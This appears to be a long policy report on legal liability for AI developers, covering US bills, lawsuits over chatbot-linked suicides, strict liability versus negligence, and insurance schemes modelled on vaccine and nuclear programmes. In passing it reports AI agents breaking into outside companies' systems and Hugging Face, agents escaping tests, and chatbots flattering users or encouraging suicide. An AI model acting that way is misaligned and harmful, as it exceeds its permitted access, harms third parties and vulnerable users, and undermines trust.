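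Schneier, a security expert, estimates that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries every second, assuming that all of its five trillion yearly searches return a summary and that 10 percent of summaries contain a mistake. The true number must be lower, since many searches return no summary. Most errors harm nobody, but even a tiny share of harmful ones could produce many claims. Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for the summary feature if it holds.

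In the United States, Google might try to rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for information that someone else provides. The law fits AI summaries poorly because Google's own system writes them.

### Bills to widen or narrow liability

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would settle by statute whether AI systems are products. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, compares AI systems to a defective toy car whose maker parents can sue. The bill would create a federal right to sue, cover companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, and restrict contract terms that limit liability. The last provision would protect chatbot users from such terms, as FELA protected railroad workers.

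One of the bill's main grounds for liability is failure to take reasonable care in design, so in that respect it would strengthen negligence liability rather than replace it. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that this bill and another by Hawley would set back American AI and the economy.

Break-ins by AI agents gave Congress a new reason to act. In 2026 developers disclosed several cases in which their models had entered outside companies' systems and government websites. The victims had no contract with the developer, but their legal position is still weak. In most states negligence law doesn't cover purely financial losses, and the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent. In August a federal appeals court ruled that under this law a person, not the AI agent, does the accessing, though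 Techdirt comments that working out which person is the hard part.

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley held a hearing on the break-ins. Hawley said that if a company recklessly builds an agent that shuts down a hospital or a bank, the people who made the agent should be responsible, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that state tort law could already apply to many such cases, but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

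Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an agent's operator would face civil and criminal liability if the operator knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. For developers, this is a negligence rule with criminal penalties. After the disclosures of 2026, a leading developer could hardly deny knowing that its agents can hack, so most disputes would be about which safeguards are reasonable.

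Other senators prefer a duty that applies before anyone is hurt. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes talks about letting the commerce secretary require developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. None of these bills has become law.

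Proposals in the other direction have also stalled. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would protect developers, unless they were reckless, from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, provided the developers publish information about how those systems work. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them.

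An executive order can't abolish state negligence law, and Congress could override state AI regulations while still allowing ordinary lawsuits. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan 2026 bill, would not override recent state laws such as California's rules on chatbots, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from using the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

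At the White House the day before the Senate hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". The document describes layers of controls and audits that companies should implement. It creates no right to sue, but where courts judge due care by industry custom, a plaintiff could present the commitments as the minimum standard of care.

### What developers changed after the lawsuits

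Character.AI and OpenAI, the first companies that families sued, both introduced protections for minors and for users in crisis. The table lists the main changes alongside the lawsuits, news reports and official actions that came shortly before them. It also includes Meta for comparison, because Meta made similar changes without facing a comparable lawsuit over its chatbots.

| Date | Developer | Change | Shortly before |
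|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Stricter content limits for minors and a reminder after an hour's use; it had recently added a pop-up with a suicide helpline | Garcia sued the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Separate model for under-18s; promised parental controls, which began in March 2025 | Texas families sued; the Texas attorney general opened an investigation |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Plans for better crisis responses and parental controls | The Raines sued the same day; 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies the day before |
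| August 2025 | Meta | Chatbots to stop discussing self-harm and romance with teenagers | Reuters exposed its chatbot rules; Hawley opened an inquiry |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls released | Federal Trade Commission inquiry; Senate hearing |
| October 2025 | Character.AI | Announced an end to open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 | Senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the previous day |
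| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates whether a user is under 18 | Seven more suits in November; California's chatbot law took effect on January 1 |

Most of these changes restrict what particular users can do with the product. They probably cost less than redesigning the underlying model, much as machine guards cost a factory less than new machines. Character.AI's ban is different because the company gave up part of its business. The loss was bearable, since its chief executive said that minors were less than a tenth of its users, and the app can't harm teenagers who stay off it.

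### Liability, publicity or regulators

The dates alone can't show which pressure mattered most, because the lawsuits, news coverage and official inquiries came at about the same time. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) appeared within hours of the Raines' filing, so the bad publicity began as soon as the legal risk did. The same-day announcements can't be a response to the filing itself, because such features take weeks to plan, though the company may have known that a suit was coming.

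Some of OpenAI's actions came before the related lawsuits. In late April 2025 it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because users complained that it was too flattering. Plaintiffs later listed flattery as a design defect, but the first death suit against the company came four months after the withdrawal. In early August, three weeks before that suit, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions. In the week before Edelson filed suits about a mass shooting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised over it. Fear of future liability could explain some of this, but publicity is the simpler explanation, at least for the withdrawn update.

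Meta restricted its chatbots about two weeks after a news investigation and a senator's inquiry. The British railways' safety campaign of 1913 is a similar case.

The May 2025 ruling in *Garcia* offers a slightly better test. It sharply raised the chance that Character.AI would have to pay, while the facts about its product were already public. If liability were the main influence, the company's largest change should have followed fairly soon. Character.AI announced that change, a ban on open-ended chat for minors, five months later, the day after senators introduced the GUARD Act. It cited questions from regulators and news reports as its reasons. That explanation should be discounted somewhat, because a company fighting several lawsuits would avoid suggesting that they had exposed a defect. The delay may also partly reflect the time needed to prepare to remove a main feature.

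Even so, liability probably did more than this comparison suggests, because lawsuits supply much of the material that journalists and politicians use. When Megan Garcia testified to the Senate in September 2025, she attached her complaint and the judge's order to her statement (Garcia 2025). The settlement may also have had a direct effect. A week after announcing it, Character.AI and the plaintiffs' lawyers said they would keep working together on youth safety, although they did not publish any binding terms.

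All three pressures probably contributed, with publicity and regulators often determining the timing. Liability alone might have produced the same changes more slowly. The dispute over railroad safety departments after 1908 is similar, except that railroads had begun paying larger claims, while AI developers were responding to damages that no court had yet awarded.

### What developers spend on safety

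No consistent public data tracks AI developers' safety spending over time, so researchers can't compare a company's spending before and after a lawsuit, or across companies that face different legal risks.

The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. The attorneys general now cite an unfulfilled computing pledge as evidence that OpenAI's concern for safety was a façade. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, a fifth of its 2023 computing power would be a small share of what it uses today. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several philanthropists, announced a fund for safety research that began with just over $10 million. Neither figure measures what a company spends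 each year on making its own products safe.

A better data series would first need to define safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so an accountant could assign the cost to either purpose. A company that wanted to convince a jury it had been careful would count the cost as safety spending. Budgets also omit precautions whose cost is lost business, which was probably most of the cost when Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors.

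Injury figures are not much better. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also said that, in its own tests, an updated model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer unsatisfactory answers across several kinds of sensitive conversation. Neither figure counts deaths or injuries, which railroads had to report under oath from 1910.

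For now, the most useful evidence is probably a dated list of specific precautions, like the plant improvements that Akey and Appel counted after *Bestfoods*. Researchers could include developers that nobody has sued and risks that no lawsuit has raised. If liability leads developers to take precautions, those precautions should spread fastest where a court is most likely to order payment. The list would be much easier to compile if a law made developers prove to the commerce secretary that they were taking reasonable steps.

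## What strict liability and negligence would do to AI developers' safety spending

Under negligence, an AI developer would spend on the precautions that a court is likely to ask about. Under strict liability, it would spend on whatever prevents harm most cheaply, including precautions that courts don't know about. But it would spend only up to the amount that victims could collect from it. There are no verdicts to study, so this comparison rests on theory and on evidence from older industries.

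### Due care when methods change every month

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to name a precaution the developer failed to take that would have prevented the injury. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who advocates strict liability for AI, expects this to be extremely difficult. In his summary of his proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he points out that under current law, not building or releasing the system doesn't count as a reasonable precaution.

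To decide what was reasonable, a jury would hear from experts and compare the developer with its competitors and with its own published safety policy. By then the developer's methods would be long out of date. *Raine* has moved so slowly that a jury might have to work out in 2028 what careful developers did in early 2025, while ignoring everything they have learned since. Developers must decide what to test now and guess how a jury will judge that choice years later.

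In Shavell's analysis, a little uncertainty about due care makes firms spend slightly too much on safety, while a lot of uncertainty can make them give up on meeting the standard. A negligence rule should therefore work better for known dangers, such as chatbots that discuss suicide with teenagers, than for new ones, such as agents that break out of a test. Industry custom is also a weak guide for new dangers. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and if none of them takes an expensive precaution, a court is unlikely to demand it.

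Negligence also favours precautions that are easy to prove in court. A jury can read a test report or a written policy, but it can't easily judge whether a developer did enough research into why its model flatters people. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million either on standard tests, which would prevent two injuries a year, or on research, which would prevent ten but which no court would require. Under negligence it would buy the tests, because they show due care, while under strict liability it would fund the research, because it would then pay for eight fewer injuries a year.

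Research can even hurt a developer in court. A developer that discovers a hazard can no longer call the harm unforeseeable, and if it invents a safeguard, plaintiffs can ask why it didn't install it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main rule for AI but warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. This especially worries him because society relies on developers to discover those risks. He proposes regulation in which officials or independent experts check that developers look for dangers properly. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, also supports liability but objects to offering it as a substitute for regulation.

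Strict liability only reduces this problem. A developer that has to pay whether or not it was careless loses less by knowing about a hazard and gains more by fixing it. Its records could still help plaintiffs prove what caused an injury. And if it knew of a serious risk and released the model anyway, it might owe punitive damages, which are extra payments meant to punish and deter.

### Harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent

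Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argued in July that developers can't fully remove the risk that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure. He was writing after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to a Reuters report he cites, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible. OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise this, which a jury might well consider careless.

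If an agent did the same damage even though its developer had monitored it as well as anyone could, Hugging Face would bear the loss under negligence. The developer would then run too many agents, as the railroad in the earlier example ran too many trains. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate rule for agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. The economic model implies that it is inadequate. How much this matters depends on how much harm careful developers would still cause, which nobody has measured.

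### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan's main argument is that AI models produce large benefits that their developers don't collect. Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes while it earns only part of the benefit, so the developer may withdraw a useful model.

He gives the example of a chatbot that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Some people could use the answers to harm themselves. Suppose the answers are worth $20 million a year to users and contribute to $5 million of harm, while the developer earns $2 million from them. Society gains $15 million on net, but under strict liability the developer loses $3 million, so it trains the chatbot to refuse. Under negligence, the developer can let the chatbot keep answering if a court would consider that reasonable.

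Misuse raises a similar problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, and he doubts any court would accept that. Liability could also change which customers a developer serves. If consumers with mental health problems bring most of the claims, a developer might sell only to businesses.

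Supporters of strict liability reply that governments should subsidise useful AI directly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about the medicine, because the developer would receive the subsidy either way and still save $3 million by refusing to answer. Only a subsidy for those answers would help, and no government could run one for every question people ask.

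This argument is persuasive where the same answer both helps and harms people, as with medicines and programming. It is much weaker for an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers, because the break-in is not part of what makes the agent useful.

Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model had clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself, a jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Either change would bring negligence closer to strict liability for the most obvious failures, while still protecting a developer whose model gave a sensible answer that turned out to be wrong.

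### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger, for which American courts already impose strict liability. He thinks courts could treat training and releasing unpredictable AI systems the same way, or that state legislatures could tell them to.

Courts may hesitate to apply this rule to AI developers. Ramakrishnan notes that they have usually applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The requirement that the activity be uncommon will also be harder to meet as more companies build powerful models.

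A statute could avoid both problems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a model bill in July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers strictly liable when their models cause any of the following within one event or twelve months:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
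- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion of property damage

The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and capable of causing such harm. Negligence and product liability would still apply to everything else, so a developer could let its models keep answering medical questions much as they do now. The computing threshold is a rough measure of danger, since a developer that trains more efficiently could build an equally capable model below it.

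### A developer that can pay a tenth of the harm

Suppose a developer's system has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a safety measure would cut that chance to 0.05 percent. The measure prevents an expected $500 million of harm a year. But if the developer can pay only $100 billion, the measure reduces its expected payments by just $50 million.

The table shows whether the developer would buy the measure at different yearly costs. The negligence column assumes that a court would require the measure and would make a careless developer pay as much as it could for any disaster.

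| Yearly cost | Worth buying for society | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Yes | Buys | Buys |
| $80 million | Yes | Doesn't buy | Buys |
| $300 million | Yes | Doesn't buy | Doesn't buy |

Negligence does better when the measure costs $80 million because taking it cuts the developer's expected liability from $100 million a year to nothing. This advantage disappears if a careless developer pays only for disasters that the measure would have prevented, or if the court has never heard of the measure. Neither rule would make the developer spend close to the $500 million that society should be willing to spend.

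The developer also has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller unless it can bring the harm below $100 billion. Reducing the harm from $1 trillion to $500 billion would be worth $500 million a year to society but nothing to the developer, which would go bankrupt in both cases. Weil makes this point in Noema using a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people.

Smaller developers reach this limit much sooner. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) lists Character.AI's bankruptcy filing among the news of October 2026, nine months after the company settled with five families. A large developer could also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, as chemical companies have done.

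### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes that when a smaller accident reveals the risk of such a catastrophe, the developer should compensate the accident's victims and also pay punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened.

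In the example, the developer can't pay $900 billion of the $1 trillion, which leaves an expected $900 million a year uncovered. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance each year of a near miss with the same cause. Punitive damages of $9 billion for each near miss would cover the gap. If the safety measure halves the chance of both events, it saves the developer $450 million in expected punitive damages and $50 million in ordinary liability, for a total of $500 million, which is what the measure is worth to society.

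The method fails if near misses are rare. If the chance of one were 0.5 percent a year, the punitive damages would have to be $180 billion, more than the developer owns. Weil accepts that his proposal wouldn't work well if developers expected few warnings before a catastrophe.

A developer could also learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. Halving only the near misses would save it $450 million a year. To address this, Weil would award punitive damages only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the smaller accident would also have reduced the larger risk. That is sensible, but a court would need to know how the two risks are related, which may be harder to establish than due care. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses.

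The law would have to change first. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't happen. He therefore thinks legislation is more likely to succeed than lawsuits. Even then, an appeals court might overturn a $9 billion award for a minor accident, because the U.S. Supreme Court has held that the Constitution seldom allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation.

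### Three objections to strict liability

Kahn reports three objections: strict liability might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

Strict liability might not work, both because developers can pay only so much and because victims would still have to prove that the AI system caused their injury. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when only a few companies have access to the evidence. That is a good reason to stop requiring such proof, but doing so wouldn't make causation easier to prove. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, partly because an insurer might take the risk more seriously than an optimistic chief executive.

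The objection about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is stronger. After releasing one, a developer can't watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw a faulty version, and it may earn nothing from each use. This puts it in a similar position to the polymer suppliers who left the implant market. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the developer strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions.

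Supporters can answer that a developer that can't fix a model later should be more careful before releasing it. Ramakrishnan replies that open release can also make people safer, because defenders can use the model to find security flaws and independent researchers can study it. He cites a prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that open Chinese models would have powerful hacking abilities within 18 months of April 2026. American victims would find it hard to collect damages from a developer in China. Five years of strict liability would therefore probably reduce American open releases by more than it reduced the danger, at least for abilities available elsewhere. But the law may be right to discourage the release of a model with a new ability to help make biological weapons.

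The third objection is that a developer that must pay for whatever a hospital does with its model may prefer to sell a finished medical service itself. It would then control how doctors use the model and keep all the profit from a risk it already bears. The Future of Life Institute's bill could strengthen this incentive, because it bans contracts that make customers cover the developer's liability. But the developer could still charge risky customers more, which may be cheaper than learning to run a medical service.

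Smaller developers may also struggle. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who argues that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The model bill's computing threshold would exempt most of them, but the people they harm would be left with negligence claims.

### A formal model of liability and safety spending

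*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one AI provider sells access to several competing firms. One example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The paper covers only ordinary accidents that more safety training can reduce, not catastrophes.

The provider first chooses how much safety data to train on, n. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm adds safety data of its own, k, and decides how much to sell. The total amount of effective safety training is

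S = k + n^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data is less useful to a firm than data about its own customers. The firm's cost for each unit it sells, before the access fee, is

cost = a + b / S^β

Here a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the cost of accidents that training can prevent, and β measures how quickly those accidents fall as training increases.

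The firm adds data until the last unit costs as much as it saves. If a unit of data costs λ, and A measures how much a rise in unit costs reduces the firm's profit, this happens at

S = (βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

If the provider has already supplied that much, the firm adds nothing. Safety training therefore rises when accidents cost the firm more, and when the firm has more profit to lose.

In the basic version, only the firms pay for accidents. The provider still invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model, but bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. It may therefore invest too little, even from the industry's point of view. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to invest more, but each bargains alone.

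Tsoy then makes the provider liable too, for a_p + b_p / S^β on each unit sold. The first part, a_p, is liability that no amount of training can remove, and the second part falls as training improves. With fees charged by usage, total safety training depends on the product of the profit margin and the preventable accident costs. Liability changes this product from

(1 − a − w) × b

to

(1 − a − a_p − w) × (b + b_p)

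where w is the cost of running the AI model and 1 is the most that any consumer would pay for the product. Liability raises the second factor, because there is more to save by preventing accidents. It lowers the first, because a less profitable business has less reason to invest. Rearranging the two expressions shows that safety training rises when

b_p / (b + b_p) > a_p / (1 − a − w)

The new liability's share of preventable accident costs must exceed the share of the margin that the unavoidable liability takes away.

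For example, suppose the margin is 0.50, b is 0.02 and β is 1. If liability adds 0.02 of preventable cost and 0.05 of unavoidable cost, the product rises from 0.010 to 0.018, and safety training rises by about 34 percent. If it adds only 0.002 of preventable cost and 0.10 of unavoidable cost, the product falls to 0.0088, and safety training falls by about 6 percent.

Tsoy doesn't compare strict liability with negligence, but this matters for the choice between them. Strict liability makes the provider pay for accidents that no training could prevent, while negligence, if courts apply it accurately, does not, so strict liability is more likely to produce the second result. But it reduces sales of a product that causes unavoidable harm, which is useful when the victims are outsiders.

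The provider may not spend more even when total safety training rises. As long as the firms do some training of their own, extra data from the provider only replaces theirs, so its value to them depends on what their own data costs, not on how expensive accidents are. In Tsoy's formulas, higher liability then increases the firms' spending and leaves the provider's unchanged. The provider spends more only when it already does all the safety training.

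If a law only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, access fees rise to cover it and nothing else changes, much like the wage offset in the coal mines. Passing on the cost doesn't weaken safety, because the provider and each firm still jointly save money by preventing accidents. But this result assumes they can bargain over the firm's safety training as well as the fee. A provider that can't check what its customers do would have more reason to take over their business.

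### When a weak standard backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, an earlier paper by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), found that a weak safety rule can make AI less safe. According to Tsoy, its model has one provider and one firm, uses a simpler formula for the cost of safety, and doesn't directly include competition or bargaining over fees. He attributes the different results to these choices.

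In Tsoy's analysis, a minimum safety level never reduces safety. A minimum below what firms already choose has no effect, and a higher one raises safety to the required level, unless it is so strict that firms stop using AI or the provider leaves the market. Due care works much like such a minimum, so a court that set it too low would do no harm in Tsoy's analysis but might do some in the earlier one. Neither analysis uses data on real companies, so the risk of backfiring is worth checking for but is not a reason to reject negligence.

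### Who can prevent each harm

The contrast between factories and coal mines suggests that liability works best when it falls on those who can prevent accidents cheaply. With AI, who can do so depends on the type of harm.

| Harm | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself | Developer | User |
| A university retrains a model badly, and it misdiagnoses patients | University | Patients |
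| A student uses ordinary programming lessons to steal | Student | Third party |
| An agent escapes from a test and breaks into a company | Developer | Third party |
| An open-weight model helps someone make a biological weapon | Developer, but only before release | Third parties |

Strict liability fits the harms the developer can prevent. Strict liability for the university's mistake would mostly raise the price of the model, although a developer that knew the university was careless should share the blame. The student should pay for the theft, but students seldom have much money, which is some reason to make the developer liable too if it ignored obvious signs of what he was planning.

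Supervising miners was expensive, but AI developers can use software to check every conversation on their own servers. A hosted model is therefore closer to a factory floor than to a mine, and liability for some kinds of misuse could work better than the coal evidence suggests. But once a developer releases a model's weights, it has even less control over users than a mine owner had over miners.

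Victims can also prevent some harm. A company that leaves a known security flaw open makes a break-in easier, and full compensation would give it less reason to fix the flaw. Comparative negligence can deal with this under either strict liability or negligence.

### Users and third parties

A business that buys access to a model can insist on paying less for a dangerous one. If it expects accidents to cost it $5 million a year, it should offer $5 million a year less, which gives the developer a reason to improve safety even without liability. As with railroad wages, this works only if the buyer can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. People who use a free chatbot can't bargain over price and can only stop using it, and a teenager who has grown attached to a chatbot may be the least likely to stop.

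Third parties can't even ask for a discount because, like Hugging Face, they didn't hire the agent. Only liability, regulation and bad publicity make their losses a cost to the developer. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest for harm that a developer's own agents do to outsiders, since the developer controls the agents and the victims can't negotiate or see what went wrong. Negligence is the better rule for advice that users ask for and for models that other companies have changed, because strict liability there would discourage useful services and make developers pay for mistakes they could hardly prevent.

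## What no-fault funds, liability caps and insurance would do

No-fault compensation would pay people harmed by AI without a trial over who was careless. It might also make developers more careful, depending on who funds the payments, but schemes called "no-fault" are funded in very different ways.

### Three ways to finance the payments

Each developer could pay scheduled amounts for the harm its own systems cause, much as a large employer pays its own workers' compensation claims. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, through either a levy that rises with the measured risk of each developer's systems or a flat levy, such as a fixed fee per user.

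Suppose a safety measure would prevent 100 injuries a year, each doing $100,000 of harm, so it is worth $10 million a year to society. The no-fault schedule pays $60,000 per injury, because such schemes usually pay less than the full loss. The table shows how much the developer would save by taking the measure, which is also the most it would spend on it.

| Who finances the payments | Developer's yearly saving | Return on a dollar that prevents $1 of harm |
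|---|---|---|
| The developer, for its own systems' harm | $6 million | 60 cents |
| Common fund; the levy follows measured risk, and the tests detect half the improvement | $3 million | 30 cents |
| Common fund; developers split the cost by market share, and this one has a quarter of the market | $1.5 million | 15 cents |
| Common fund; the levy is fixed | Nothing | Nothing |

Sixty cents is less than the dollar that strict liability should return in theory, but it may be more than lawsuits actually return. If only one victim in five won a lawsuit and collected the full $100,000, the measure would save the developer $2 million.

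A levy based on measured risk works only as well as that risk is measured. If developers know the tests in advance, they can train their models to pass them, and the levy will then reward higher scores even if injuries don't fall.

The schemes also differ in how much of the right to sue they preserve. Workers' compensation took away most of that right in exchange for guaranteed payment. A similar exchange could give AI developers more reason to be careful than they have now, if each paid for the harm its own systems caused. A flat fund that replaced lawsuits would remove any legal incentive to invest in safety. Letting victims collect from the fund and sue for the rest of their losses would preserve some of that incentive, but developers would have little reason to support a fund that didn't protect them from juries. A compromise would allow lawsuits only against reckless developers.

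In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers national compensation funds the worst form of insurance for moral hazard. His example is the American fund for oil spills, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. He thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation.

### The vaccine injury programme

A nearly flat excise tax on vaccines has funded the US vaccine injury programme since 1988. In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales. Congress created the programme in 1986 to compensate injured people and keep manufacturers in business. The tax is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so the tax on a measles, mumps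 and rubella shot is $2.25.

A person seeking compensation for a vaccine injury first files a claim against the government in a federal court. If the injury is on an official table and began within the listed time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the claimant must prove causation. No claimant has to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The fund pays medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and it pays $250,000 for a death. Congress set both amounts in 1986 and had not raised them by 2025. By then the fund had paid roughly $5 billion to more than 10,000 people.

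Claimants who reject the court's decision can still sue the manufacturer, but only on narrow grounds. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled out claims that a vaccine's design was defective. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that nobody would then ensure manufacturers improved their vaccines as science advanced, but the majority thought regulators did this.

Like any flat levy, the tax gives a manufacturer no reason to make a safer vaccine. It also doesn't fall on everyone who could prevent an injury. In recent years, about half of new claims have concerned shoulder injuries from badly placed injections, which depend on the person giving the shot.

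The programme's effect on safety is hard to isolate because the 1986 act also required health workers to report injuries, and the Food and Drug Administration must approve every vaccine before sale. Regulators have clearly helped make vaccines safer. In 1999, for example, a manufacturer withdrew a rotavirus vaccine about a year after its approval because injury reports had linked it to bowel obstruction in infants and officials had stopped recommending it.

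The United States has no approval process for AI models comparable to the one for vaccines, so copying the vaccine fund would remove lawsuits without much to replace them. The fund's table of presumed injuries is a better feature to copy. Causation is the main obstacle in cases like *Raine*, and a fund could presume it when chat logs showed, for example, that a model had encouraged a suicide shortly before the death. Someone would have to decide which kinds of conversation to include in the table, and researchers know far less about the effects of these conversations than about those of vaccines.

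### Nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, electric utilities would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and no insurer wanted to cover a meltdown alone. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy insurance, limited their liability, and committed the government to cover losses above the private insurance, up to that limit. Insurers pooled their money to provide the private coverage through a group now called American Nuclear Insurers.

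The scheme now has two layers. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, though Congress has promised to consider further help for victims. According to Trout, Congress added the shared layer in 1975 and phased out government cover because it worried that operators would rely on a public rescue.

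Victims keep the right to sue, but the operator's insurance pays even if a supplier was to blame. In the most serious accidents, operators also give up defences based on fault, which makes their liability strict. Regulators decided that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was not serious enough for this rule. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for it. No accident has yet drawn on the shared layer of coverage.

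The limit is low compared with the cost of the worst accidents. In 2016 Japan's government put the total cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly $200 billion at the time. A cap limits what a firm pays, as a shortage of assets does, but it also protects firms that could pay more. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster, the safety measure saves the developer $50 million a year. A $16 billion cap would reduce that saving to $8 million.

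The shared layer does little to reward an operator for its own safety, since the operator pays the same whether the accident happens at its plant or someone else's. The layer should have given operators a reason to watch one another, but Trout notes that they built an effective system for doing so only after Three Mile Island, when they saw that one careless company could ruin the whole industry. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. They also founded a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own, which covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. The institute once forced out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

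*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that serious incidents such as partial core melts then declined sharply. Federal regulation also tightened after 1979, so the decline can't be credited entirely to the insurers and the institute. Insurers did seem to understand the risk. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident every 400 reactor-years. The government estimated one every 20,000, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. American Nuclear Insurers also inspects plants and charges riskier ones more, but it was already insuring operators before Three Mile Island, and that did not prevent the accident.

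### What AI proposals have borrowed

Proposals for AI borrow several features from the nuclear scheme. Trout argues that developers should be strictly liable for a narrow set of catastrophes, up to a limit, and that nobody else should be liable for them. Benjamin Gil Friedman's 2025 proposal for "shared residual liability" would make leading AI companies jointly pay for losses that the responsible company couldn't cover, much like the shared nuclear layer. Trout and colleagues outline layered coverage in which private insurers would pay first, followed by an industry mutual and investors in catastrophe bonds, and the government would cover the largest losses.

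Making only the developer liable would simplify claims and avoid having several companies buy insurance for the same risk. But a customer that had changed the model or connected it to dangerous equipment would no longer have to pay for a disaster it could have prevented.

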